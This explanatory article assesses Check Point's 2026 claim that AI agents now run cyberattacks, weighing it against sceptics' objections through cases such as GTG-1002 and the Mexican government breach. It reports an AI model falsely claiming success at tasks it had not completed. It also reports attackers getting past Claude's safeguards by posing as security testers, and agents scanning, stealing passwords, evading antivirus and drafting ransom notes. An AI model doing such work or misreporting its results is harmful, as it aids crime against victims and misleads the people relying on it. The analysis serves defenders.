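# Check Point's July 2026 report that AI now runs cyberattack operations

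## The report and the terms it uses

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is a 56-page survey of how artificial intelligence is changing computer crime and the defence against it. Check Point Research is the research arm of Check Point Software Technologies, a NASDAQ-listed company based in Tel Aviv that sells security products to more than 100,000 organisations. The report came out on 14 July 2026 and is the second in an annual series. The first edition (Check Point Research, 2025), published on 30 April 2025, treated AI as a "force multiplier" that made known methods of attack faster and cheaper. The new edition's main claim is that AI now carries out intrusions itself.

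The report has seven chapters. Lotem Finkelstein, vice-president of Check Point Research, wrote the introduction. The second chapter covers how attackers get hold of AI, write malicious software with it, use it inside a victim's network, and search for software flaws faster with it. The third covers attacks on AI systems themselves. The fourth deals with forged voices, faces and identity documents, and the fifth with the sensitive data that employees send to outside AI services. The sixth describes Check Point's own products. In the last chapter, Fred Streefland, a security executive at the company, advises chief information security officers, who are responsible for their organisations' security.

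The passage on AI as a "live attack operator", which drew most of the headlines, fills about two of the report's 56 pages. Every intrusion it describes comes from an investigation that another organisation published first. Check Point's own telemetry, the data its products collect from customers' systems, supports other parts of the report, such as the figures on data leaks.

Check Point also sells defences against AI-powered attacks. In the sixth chapter, the company says that defending against these attacks requires a product driven by advanced AI, and then describes its own. Streefland recommends "the suggested Check Point products". This commercial interest is not evidence against the cases, but it is a good reason to consult the original investigations.

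### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, and whatever the intruder does there. It usually takes many steps, and security specialists call the whole series the attack chain. *Lifecycle of a ransomware incident*, a one-page guide from CERT NZ, New Zealand's government computer emergency response team, splits the chain into three phases: the attacker finds a way in, spreads through the network and prepares, and then does the damage. (Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for its return.) The ATT&CK catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit, divides the chain more finely, listing 15 goals that attackers pursue.

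Two of those goals come before entry. Attackers scout the target for internet-facing servers and the software running on them, and they gather what they need, such as rented machines, stolen passwords and tools. To get in, they may trick an employee by email, log in with a password someone else stole, or use an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw to gain access or control.

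The first machine attackers reach is rarely the one they want, so they run their own code on it, set up a way back in if they lose the connection, and try to gain administrator privileges. They hide among normal activity and may switch off security software. They look for passwords, map the network, and move from one compromised machine to others, which specialists call lateral movement. Throughout, they need a channel for controlling the compromised machines, and software built for that purpose is called a command-and-control framework. Finally, they gather the data they came for and copy it out, and some also encrypt or destroy what remains.

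Real attackers skip some of these steps and repeat others. For example, they may return to the second machine after finding a password on the fourth. The middle phase in particular takes patience and knowledge, because nearly every command returns a screen of text that someone has to understand before choosing the next command. AI agents have raised the question of whether a person has to do this.

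### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to tools that let it run commands and act on the results over many steps. A chatbot produces text, so someone who asks one how to search a server for passwords gets an explanation, and perhaps a short program, but must run the program themselves and report any errors back.

Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, is an agent for programmers. It can open the files in a project, run commands, read the output and connect to outside services. A programmer who wants to fix a failing program can leave the agent to run it, read the error, change the code and run it again until it works, without having to copy code and error messages back and forth.

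An intruder's work follows much the same pattern. According to MITRE's record of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used Claude Code to do things that a chatbot could only describe. They had it research a flaw in a target's system, write an attack for that flaw and develop the full exploit before they used it. They also had it collect passwords and system settings from compromised machines and organize the stolen material in files for removal. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, uses the stages in the same MITRE catalogue to sort a year of real attacks involving AI.

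### Assistant, operator, fully automated attack

Check Point distinguishes between AI as an assistant, which helps a person prepare an attack, and AI as an operator, which does the hands-on work during one. A fully automated attack goes further than either, with no person directing the steps between setting the goal and the result.

Suppose a thief wants a freight company's customer records. The company exchanges files with its clients through a server, and the server's software has a published flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

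With AI as an assistant, the thief asks a chatbot to explain the notice that describes the flaw and to draft an exploit. The first draft fails, so the thief pastes in the error message and gets a second draft, which works. The thief then lists the other machines on the network, guesses that the backup server holds the records, finds a password for it, logs in, and copies the database out. The thief types every command in these steps, and the model never connects to the freight company's network.

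With AI as an operator, the thief starts an agent, gives it the server's address and tells it to break in. The agent writes the exploit, runs it, reads the error and fixes the code. Once inside, it lists forty machines and stops to report. The thief picks the backup server. The agent finds the password, logs in and reports three databases. The thief picks one, and the agent copies it out. By then the thief has typed three instructions and the agent has run perhaps two hundred commands.

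In the fully automated version, the thief types one instruction, to obtain the freight company's customer records. Overnight, the agent finds the server, the flaw, the backup machine and the right database, and copies the records to the thief's computer.

The freight company loses the same records in all three versions, and its logs may look much alike, since a log shows which commands ran but seldom who decided to run them. The versions differ in who made the choices. As an operator, the agent entered nearly all the commands, but a person still chose the machine and the database. Counting commands would put the AI's share at about 99 percent and leave out both of those decisions.

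"Operator" therefore applies whether a thief steps in three times or three hundred, so long as the agent does the hands-on work. Check Point's usual phrase, "minimal human direction", falls somewhere in that range, short of full automation. A later case comes closer to full automation. Criminals have adopted ARTEX, an AI platform for testing network defences by attacking them. Its users can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement, according to Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026).

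The vocabulary is also unsettled. MITRE's catalogue describes Anthropic's espionage case as "AI-orchestrated", while MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to its October release, lists an "AI-assisted breach" of Mexican government infrastructure. Check Point uses that breach as one of its main examples of AI as an operator. Check Point also uses "operator" in two senses. In the report, the "single operator" who broke into nine Mexican government agencies is a person. The download page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), describes the same event as "1 AI Operator Breached 9 Government Agencies", a phrase that leaves out the person.

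### How the story travelled

The press release, Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), is dated 13 July on the company's website, a day before the report. In it, the company credited its account of the Mexican breach to "industry reports" and stated that AI "now runs live intrusions with minimal human direction". On its publication page the next day, Check Point Research wrote that AI "now runs the operation", without the qualification about human direction.

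The Straits Times, a Singapore daily, was more careful in its text than in its headline. Lee (2026), in *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, reported that AI tools had for the first time automated "significant parts" of intrusions. Lee also said more about the human role than Check Point had, explaining that in the espionage campaign humans set the objectives, reviewed the AI's output and intervened at key decision points. Even so, Lee wrote that AI "autonomously executed cyberattacks", with the Mexican breach as the example.

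Trade publications varied more. *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks* (Davison, 2026), on the South African site IT-Online, repeats the press release almost word for word and adds only some remarks on African businesses from a Check Point employee. Joseph Gabriel Lagonsin wrote two articles on the same day for two sister sites. The milder one is *AI now runs parts of cyber attacks, Check Point says* (Lagonsin, 2026). The headline of the other, *AI now drives live cyber attacks, Check Point says* (Lagonsin, 2026), leaves out "parts of".

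The technology site tech.co made the strongest claim. In *AI: The New Head Operator in Today's Cyber Attacks*, Mousicos (2026) wrote that AI is "now in charge of running whole operations". But the article's example is the Mexican breach, which it describes as the work of a human attacker who ran two commercial AI tools together. The article also presents a data-leak figure for one industry as a figure for all industries.

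The claims that AI runs "significant parts" of an operation and that it runs "whole operations" need different evidence. The first is true if an agent handles the lateral movement while a person picks the targets. The second, taken literally, requires something like an attacker who starts the operation and leaves it to run unattended, and a person running two tools across 34 sessions falls far short of that. The number of articles doesn't strengthen the second claim, because the coverage largely repeats the same few cases.

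Everyone in this dispute accepts that attackers use AI, but they disagree about four things. The first is whether people or AI did the work, and in particular made the decisions, in the intrusions that Check Point cites. The second is whether attackers still need skill of their own, or whether a beginner with an agent can now do what once took a trained team. The third is how quickly attackers exploit a flaw once it becomes public, and so how long the patch window is, meaning the time defenders have to install a fix. The fourth is how common AI-run attacks are among all intrusions.

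## Check Point's case that AI now runs attacks

Check Point makes its argument across the July report, the press release and earlier publications. It says that AI agents executed thousands of commands in real intrusions, that people stepped in only between stretches of that work, and that both a state-linked espionage group and a lone criminal operated this way. From this it concludes that defenders can no longer assume that a human sets the pace of an attack.

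### The premises and the conclusion

The thousands of commands come mainly from the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, according to Check Point Research. Running that many commands involves many small decisions, such as which error to fix or which password to try. Check Point Research also cites GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, Claude Code reportedly did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, from scouting to sorting stolen data.

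The attacker in Mexico typed 1,088 instructions over about seven weeks, about one for every five commands the agent ran. Check Point Research describes AI as doing the operational work "between check-ins", and Check Point's press release refers to "minimal human direction between steps". The ratio supports the claim that the agent did most of the hands-on work, but the attacker stayed involved, and we can't tell from the ratio whether a typical instruction was "continue" or a detailed plan.

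Check Point's premise about who runs these attacks matters because GTG-1002 was easy to dismiss on its own. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) recounts that many observers saw it as a state-sponsored experiment. A few months later, a criminal with no known state backing used a similar set-up to make money and left a forensic record. Attackers with different motives in different countries had settled on the same commercial product, which Check Point Research called "operational consensus, not coincidence". The inference is reasonable, since people who don't know each other seldom settle on the same method if it fails. The method is also easy to copy. In late 2025, legitimate security researchers released RAPTOR, a free set of files that turns Claude Code into an agent for finding software flaws and writing exploits or fixes for them. Check Point Research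 has since found criminals sharing it on their forums.

In its July report, Check Point names pace, rather than any new technique, as the most significant shift of the year. The techniques in these cases, such as network scanning and lateral movement, are all older than AI. Check Point Research argues in the digest that attackers now work faster, and that one person can attack more at once and draw on more technical fields. Defenders have long benefited from the delays that occur because a human intruder has to read, think, type and sleep, and defences built for that "human attack tempo" now come too late.

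The argument about pace is stronger than the headlines suggest because it doesn't require full automation. Even if a person chooses every target, an agent that carries out the steps between those choices can let the intruder move through a network faster than the defenders respond. Evidence that humans made the important decisions would therefore refute the claim that AI runs the operation, but not the claim about pace.

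However, the evidence on pace is weaker than the evidence on volume. The Mexican figures average 156 commands a session, but that average is little help in judging pace without the length of the sessions. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* cites Gambit Security, which investigated the breach, as observing that the attacker moved faster than human security teams could. The July report gives only a span of weeks for the Mexican breach. It times just one live intrusion closely enough to show speed, in which an agent worked through a compromised network and copied out a database in less than an hour.

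### From "force multiplier" to "operator"

Check Point made a weaker claim in 2025. In the introduction to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025*, Lotem Finkelstein wrote that AI "enhances efficiency, scale, and impact" for businesses and attackers alike. In 2026, the company summed up that position as "force multiplier". The 2025 report's chapter on attackers dealt mostly with impersonation, stolen AI accounts, malicious software and the sorting of stolen data. The report described malware written by AI as still "in the early stages of development".

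The 2025 report contained something close to the operator idea, but with a security researcher in charge. In a worked example, the researcher asks a model to download a home router's software, find the programs reachable from the network, build a tool to test one of them for flaws, and then run and improve the tool. The researcher checks the result at each stage, picks the program to attack, and finally leaves the AI running while doing another task. Check Point's researchers judged that most of the necessary technology already existed and that the hard part was connecting it reliably.

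In the press release for that edition, Finkelstein named "digital twins", AI replicas that can mimic how a particular person thinks and behaves, as the imminent shift (Check Point, 2025). So the company had not publicly committed itself to the idea of AI-run intrusions before the cases appeared. That counts slightly in its favour, since it was not defending an old prediction.

Nine months later, Check Point's position had barely changed. Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey published on 28 January, still used the heading "AI as a Force Multiplier Across Cyber Attacks" and listed more convincing deception, faster scouting and quicker malware development under it. In the press release from Check Point (2026), Finkelstein said attackers were moving towards more automation, "with early signs of autonomous techniques emerging". Anthropic had disclosed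 GTG-1002 in November, so that case alone had not persuaded Check Point to change its description.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, published on 29 March 2026, was similarly cautious. It reported "early signs" that AI was being used as a working part of live operations. Its main example was RAPTOR, which is not a criminal tool, but the researchers inferred from the interest on criminal forums that attackers were probably testing something similar in private. They also wrote that most forum users still typed requests into a model as if it were a search engine, while the capable attackers combined security expertise with a disciplined way of working with AI.

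Eight weeks later, on 26 May, Check Point Research published the March-April digest with a section headed "AI as Live Attack Operator". The researchers wrote that AI use had advanced "from development and planning to real-time operational deployment" during those two months. They based this mainly on the Mexican breach and on Bissa Scanner, a campaign that broke into hundreds of websites and collected the passwords and keys stored on their servers.

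But both operations began before March. The Mexican breach ran from late December to mid-February, and Bissa Scanner had been active since September 2025. Only the publications about them were new in the spring. Gambit Security first wrote about the Mexican breach on 24 February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The investigation of Bissa Scanner also came out in April. Attackers were therefore already working this way when Check Point wrote of "early signs" in January and again in March.

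Check Point was right to revise its view when better evidence arrived, but its dating is wrong. The jump from "early signs" to "operator" in eight weeks looks like a sudden change in what attackers do, but much of it reflects when investigators published their findings.

Check Point's claim then grew more than its evidence did. In May, Check Point Research concluded that AI "now operates as an attack component". By July, it said on its web page for the annual report that AI was running the whole operation. In between, the company added two intrusions to its list, and it describes both in a single short paragraph.

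### Headline and body

Check Point makes its boldest claims in promotional texts and is more careful in its technical pages. In the March-April digest, Check Point Research described Claude Code's role in Mexico as an "interactive exploitation assistant", even though the section's heading calls AI an operator. In its blog post about the digest, the company called AI "the operational core of the attack" and wrote that such attacks had passed into "routine criminal deployment", a claim based on a handful of cases.

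The July press release makes the strongest claim. In it, Finkelstein said that AI now runs operations "as a sole operation", and that these used to take a skilled team. He may mean that AI works alone, or that one attacker with AI can do what once took a team. The Mexican breach fits the second reading and contradicts the first, since a person typed instructions throughout. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* omits the phrase, quoting Finkelstein only from the next sentence onwards.

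Check Point Research's July report lists "live intrusion support" among the ways attackers use AI. A later passage, on AI as a live attack operator, covers five intrusions. In one of them, Bissa Scanner, the report places AI "one step back from exploitation". The attacker used it to understand and improve the scanning software and to decide which victims deserved more attention, which by the company's own distinction is closer to an assistant's role. In another, attackers used two models "at multiple stages" of a campaign against FortiGate network firewalls, but the passage doesn't explain who did what. The report describes the other three intrusions (GTG-1002, the Mexican breach and the database theft) in terms that fit an operator.

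Critics of the report can also cite a sentence on the page before, where Check Point Research writes that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs". That sentence ends a passage on how attackers build their tools, so it doesn't directly address live intrusions. The company could consistently hold that AI needs human judgement to write software but much less to operate inside a network. However, it never makes that argument, and elsewhere in the chapter it says the most dangerous attackers are those who have learned to have AI link several stages of an attack without their intervention.

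The report's contributors also disagree about its main finding. Fred Streefland tells security chiefs to think of AI as a live attacker, but he calls the shrinking patch window the "most important element" of the chapter. The chapter on Check Point's products also puts speed first. A security chief who read only those two chapters would worry about speed but have little reason to think that AI was running attacks.

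The press release's phrase "minimal human direction between steps" is the most defensible wording in any of these texts. "Between steps" limits the claim to what happens after a person has chosen a step, and the cases broadly support that narrower claim.

### Where the evidence comes from

Finkelstein's introduction to the July report uses "we" throughout, as in "We documented intrusions" and "We watched criminal groups breach government agencies at scale", but others documented these attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic's threat intelligence team found and stopped GTG-1002. Gambit Security reconstructed the Mexican breach. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* is the original account of the Bissa scanner campaign. The security company Sysdig investigated the theft of the database, and an independent researcher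 who writes the blog Cyber and Ramen traced the attacks on FortiGate devices.

Check Point Research names only Anthropic in the passage and credits the other four through links, which a reader of a printed copy would miss. Check Point credited Gambit by name in its May blog post. The plural "criminal groups" is also odd, because the report's only such case involves a single attacker who breached nine agencies.

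Check Point's own investigations cover other subjects. Its researchers discovered VoidLink, a command-and-control framework that one developer built with an AI coding tool. They analysed FunkSec, a ransomware group that had probably used AI to help write its encryption program, and KONNI, a North Korean group that used AI to write a backdoor for Windows computers. They read the internal chats of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen, whose administrator had built a management tool in three days with AI's help. They also found two flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic has fixed, and a hidden route through which ChatGPT could leak a user's data, which OpenAI has closed.

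This substantial original work shows that criminals build tools with AI and that AI products have security vulnerabilities, but none of it shows an AI agent operating inside a victim's network. Check Point's first-hand evidence supports the older claim that AI assists attackers, but its newer claim that AI runs attacks depends on others' findings.

Check Point's endorsement therefore doesn't independently confirm the cases. Citing both Gambit's report and Check Point's as evidence counts the Mexican breach twice. Check Point's comparison of the cases does have some value, because it shows that five investigators with different kinds of access reached compatible findings. Anthropic could see its own model's activity, for instance, while Gambit and The DFIR Report worked from the attackers' servers. A mistake or exaggeration by one investigator would not explain the others' findings.

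GTG-1002 is the weakest of the five. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for it, so other defenders could not search their own records for the same attacker. The July report notes that this limited independent verification. Check Point's earlier March-April digest went further, acknowledging that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure for that reason.

### Why the way the cases came to light worries Check Point

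In the introduction to the July report, Finkelstein concedes that in most of the cases, attackers' mistakes or monitoring by the company that supplied the model revealed the AI's role, rather than the victims' defences. Check Point Research wrote in the March-April digest that all the operations it covered came to light in one of these two ways. For example, The DFIR Report discovered Bissa Scanner through a server that the attacker had left exposed, with more than 13,000 files on it.

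Check Point takes the small number of known cases, each discovered partly by luck, as a warning that they are a minimum and over-represent careless attackers, though so few cases could also be seen as a weakness in its argument. An agent's commands look much like a skilled person's, so tools that watch for suspicious behaviour do not single them out. An attacker who secures the server leaves no such record for researchers to find. An attacker who runs a model on private machines has no provider watching, and one who uses a stolen AI account looks to the provider like the legitimate customer. According to the digest, such operations "remain unclassified".

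The reasoning is sound, but it cannot show how many operations went undetected. That number could be large or close to zero, and the known cases would look the same. Check Point's own findings suggest that the number is limited. Its July report describes privately run models as "more aspirational than practical" for criminals and finds that most attackers still prefer commercial ones. Providers therefore have at least a chance of noticing these attackers, although stolen accounts make this harder.

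Check Point also conflates failing to notice an intruder with failing to notice that the intruder was an AI agent. The first is a serious failure of defence, but the second may not matter much, because a company can block a stolen password without knowing who or what was using it. If an agent's commands resemble a skilled person's, defences that catch skilled people should also catch agents, provided those defences act quickly enough.

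## The case that AI is still a tool in human hands

Most of the objections to the claim in Check Point's July report date from November 2025, when security researchers raised them against Anthropic in the days after it disclosed GTG-1002. They argued that people had chosen the targets and judged the results, that the techniques were familiar and detectable, that outsiders couldn't check the claims, and that the companies making such claims profit from them. These objections also apply to Check Point's report, though the one about checking is much weaker now because investigators of some later cases recovered the attackers' own records.

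Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated how much the AI did by itself. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the disclosure "marketing guff" in a post that appears in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, a repost of a BleepingComputer story. He wrote that AI was "a super boost" but that it doesn't think. Others accept that AI did much of the work but deny that this changes much. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Bob Rudis, a vice-president at the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, granted that AI speeds things up for a "TINY FRACTION" of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but he didn't think it was a fundamental change. Proof that an agent ran thousands of commands in a real intrusion would count against the charge of exaggeration, but Rudis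 could accept that proof and still hold his view.

### People chose the targets and judged the results

Anthropic itself supplied much of the evidence for this argument. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, described the human role in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People built the software that directed Claude, and he called building it the hardest part. A person entered each target, and Claude tested for weaknesses only after someone had reviewed its scan. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called this "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She doubted that AI could link the complex phases of an attack without people checking its work.

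Klein's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement on X, which described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". PC Gamer also noted that the 80 to 90 percent figure referred to "tactical operations" in Anthropic's full report but to the whole campaign on its website. The critics were right that Anthropic's publicity overstated the AI's autonomy. Their argument applies equally to the Mexican breach, where a person typed instructions throughout, so neither attack can be called fully automated.

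But the head of a criminal gang also chooses targets and approves results, while the gang's hackers do the hacking. Klein estimated that the espionage campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. If he is right, AI replaced most of the team but not the person in charge. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" in themselves, but it worried him that the AI largely coordinated them.

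Other critics doubted that the AI could have worked well enough. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why a model would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time and frustrate everyone else. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (17 November 2025), Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne noted that Claude had often reported success at tasks it hadn't completed. He suggested that this might explain why the attackers got into only a few of about 30 organisations.

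Tentler misreads the number, which is Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. An agent can do nine-tenths of the work and still fail against most targets, which is roughly what Anthropic described. A spy may be satisfied with getting into a few organisations out of 30, even though a programmer might abandon a tool that failed so often. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, pointed out in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* that the low success rate could mean either that the AI had serious limitations or that the targets' defences worked.

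Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known as MalwareTech who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, has raised the most detailed recent doubts about AI's reliability. *Machine Speed is a lie*, which he published on his blog in September 2026, cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model reputed to be the best at hacking, took over a practice network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended. Hutchins puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and argues that a criminal could hire several people for that amount.

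That result describes a model from the spring of 2026, and its success rate was still rising when the institute's budget ran out. In October, International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites, for $50 according to the headline. Breaking into a website is usually much easier than taking over a corporate network, so the prices aren't comparable. Still, a hundred breached sites are strong evidence that attackers can get useful work out of these models.

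### The techniques were familiar and detectable

On 14 November 2025, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques in Anthropic's report were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". On Mastodon, he added that the effect on defenders' work "should likely be zero". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* includes Card's complaint that most organisations can't even stop staff choosing bad passwords or fix the servers they know about. Card wrote that attackers "still wreck them with bash scripts", which are short lists of ordinary commands.

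These two points are in tension because Beaumont's reassurance holds for organisations that have set up their detections and act on them, whereas Card was describing organisations that haven't. If a short script is enough to break into a company, an agent that writes and runs scripts can break in too.

In its July report, Check Point Research calls the attack techniques "mostly familiar" and says that AI has changed how quickly and cheaply the work is done and how little expertise it requires. Someone who believes that AI has changed only speed and cost could agree with nearly all of that. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), from a rival security company, describes attackers and defenders moving faster through familiar operations and calls the evidence for entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026)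 reports the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

The real disagreement is about how much speed matters. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at Sophos, told TechRadar in 2025 that defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice and stop an attack. Suppose a company takes an hour to respond to an alarm that goes off when an intruder copies a stored password. That is fast enough to stop a person who needs three hours to reach the main server, but too slow to stop an AI agent that needs thirty minutes, even if the alarm works and the technique is decades old.

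Hutchins, although a sceptic, provides some of the best evidence for this. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. In his experience, the most common failure is that security software detects the intruder and raises an alarm, but the organisation reacts too slowly. Containment can take days. Familiar techniques are therefore already succeeding despite existing detections.

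Hutchins denies that AI is responsible. The times had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and automated attacks are far older. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. He writes that a language model is slow compared with programs like these.

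But a worm repeats a fixed routine, while an intruder in a company's network usually has to choose each step based on what the last one revealed. MalwareTech says that people still do most of the lateral movement, which was part of what the agent did in the Mexican breach. Hutchins thinks a simple script could handle it on most networks and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. That may be true, but a commercial agent spares them the trouble of writing one, so his explanation for why they hadn't automated this work is a poor reason to expect that they won't.

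Hutchins also said in September that AI-automated attacks were "extremely rare". Opinion in the industry has since divided. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* on 1 December that some companies blamed AI for a surge in attacks, while others disagreed.

### Outsiders could not check the claims

Much of the criticism in November 2025 was that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 left out indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's machines. Murray put these first among the missing details because investigators usually publish them. Beaumont thought their absence "strongly suggests" that the company didn't want anyone to challenge its account. On 16 November, a security specialist who writes as djnn listed other omissions, including the names of the attackers' tools and any way to recognise an AI agent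 on a network. The Stack contrasted Anthropic with the security company Volexity, which had published indicators a month earlier in a report on a China-linked group that used language models.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. That may have protected some organisations, but it gave public critics nothing to examine. Bell said in SC Media that statements from victims, confirmation by a government, and analysis by independent researchers could also corroborate the claim. He added that victims and governments often take time to speak, so their silence in the first days didn't disprove it.

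Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics implied, because an address or a file signature can show that an attack took place but not whether a person or an agent entered the commands. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from several clues, including the attackers' nonsensical decisions and the pace of their campaigns, and it warned that no single clue was conclusive. To check Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent, outsiders would need logs, which Tentler requested, showing what people typed and what Claude then did.

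Investigators of the Mexican breach recovered such records from the attacker's servers. Check Point Research contrasted this "recovered forensic record" with the missing indicators in its March-April digest. This is a good reply to the objection about Anthropic's secrecy, because another company reconstructed the Mexican case from the attacker's own files. However, those files also contain the instructions the attacker typed, so they support the critics' argument about human control.

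### The companies making the claims have something to sell

Anthropic gains attention when it reports that its model is powerful enough for foreign spies to use. In AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better", according to Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released its own models for anyone to download.

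Anthropic had also overclaimed before. According to The Stack, its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, wrote in 2024 that one of its models could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a non-expert audience.

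But the 2025 disclosure was partly unflattering to Anthropic, which admitted that spies had used its product and that the product had fabricated some of its findings. An advertisement would have left out the fabrications, which critics then used against the company.

Check Point sells protection, so it benefits more directly from customers' fear of AI attacks. According to Hutchins, this interest distorts publications across the security industry. Marketing staff add a bold conclusion to a researcher's careful article, and the researcher later tells him the conclusion is wrong. He doesn't name Check Point, but this process would explain why the company's headlines make stronger claims than its technical pages.

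One of Hutchins's examples of hype is PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a New York University research project that nobody had used in a real attack. Check Point Research still includes it in the technical pages of the July report, shortly after stating that malware of this type has been "seen in the wild". It describes PromptLock as closer to a proof of concept than to something used at scale, but doesn't mention that academics made it.

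A security company's commercial motive matters less when its evidence comes from an attacker's own server than when it offers only a percentage. Findings that go against that motive are more credible. Sophos also sells protection and would gain from announcing a new kind of threat, so its finding that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks deserves more weight than the same finding from a company with nothing to sell.

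## Anthropic's earlier reports of AI-run intrusions

In August 2025, eleven months before Check Point's report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described its model, Claude, as both a technical consultant and an "active operator" in a criminal's attacks. In November, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign GTG-1002. Check Point's list of five intrusions includes GTG-1002 but not the earlier case. The earlier case still shows how much Anthropic's own account of human involvement could change. In both cases, the attackers got around Claude's safeguards by presenting their work as legitimate security testing.

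### The extortion case of August 2025

A criminal whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in to work networks remotely, looking for vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it identified the important servers and extracted passwords. It also wrote malicious tools and reworked them when Windows' built-in antivirus detected them. It copied patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's restricted documents, then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay. Finally, it drafted a ransom note for each victim, demanding between $75,000 and $500,000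 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days.

The person supplied the goal and a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code used throughout. The file set out preferred techniques, a way of ranking targets and a checklist for each new network. Anthropic called it "simply a preferential guide" and wrote that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to break in and which data to take. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop.

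Three months later, Anthropic described the same case differently, writing that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The two descriptions are compatible if the criminal prompted Claude often but let it make most of the choices. However, the August report has no count of instructions or approvals that would settle this, and its sample documents are Anthropic's simulations. The company first presented the case as one in which AI made strategic decisions, then cited it as a human-directed operation that GTG-1002 had surpassed.

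### GTG-1002: detection, targets and attribution

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated detection systems alerted staff to suspicious activity. Over the next ten days, they worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The hearing is transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

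The roughly 30 targets were in several countries and included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the few that the attackers got into.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that he couldn't reveal all the evidence. Graham said the operators worked Chinese business hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

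Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that such a group, with access to private models, would use one from an American company that could watch what the group did. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that American models were the best available. This explanation suited him, because he was also using the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

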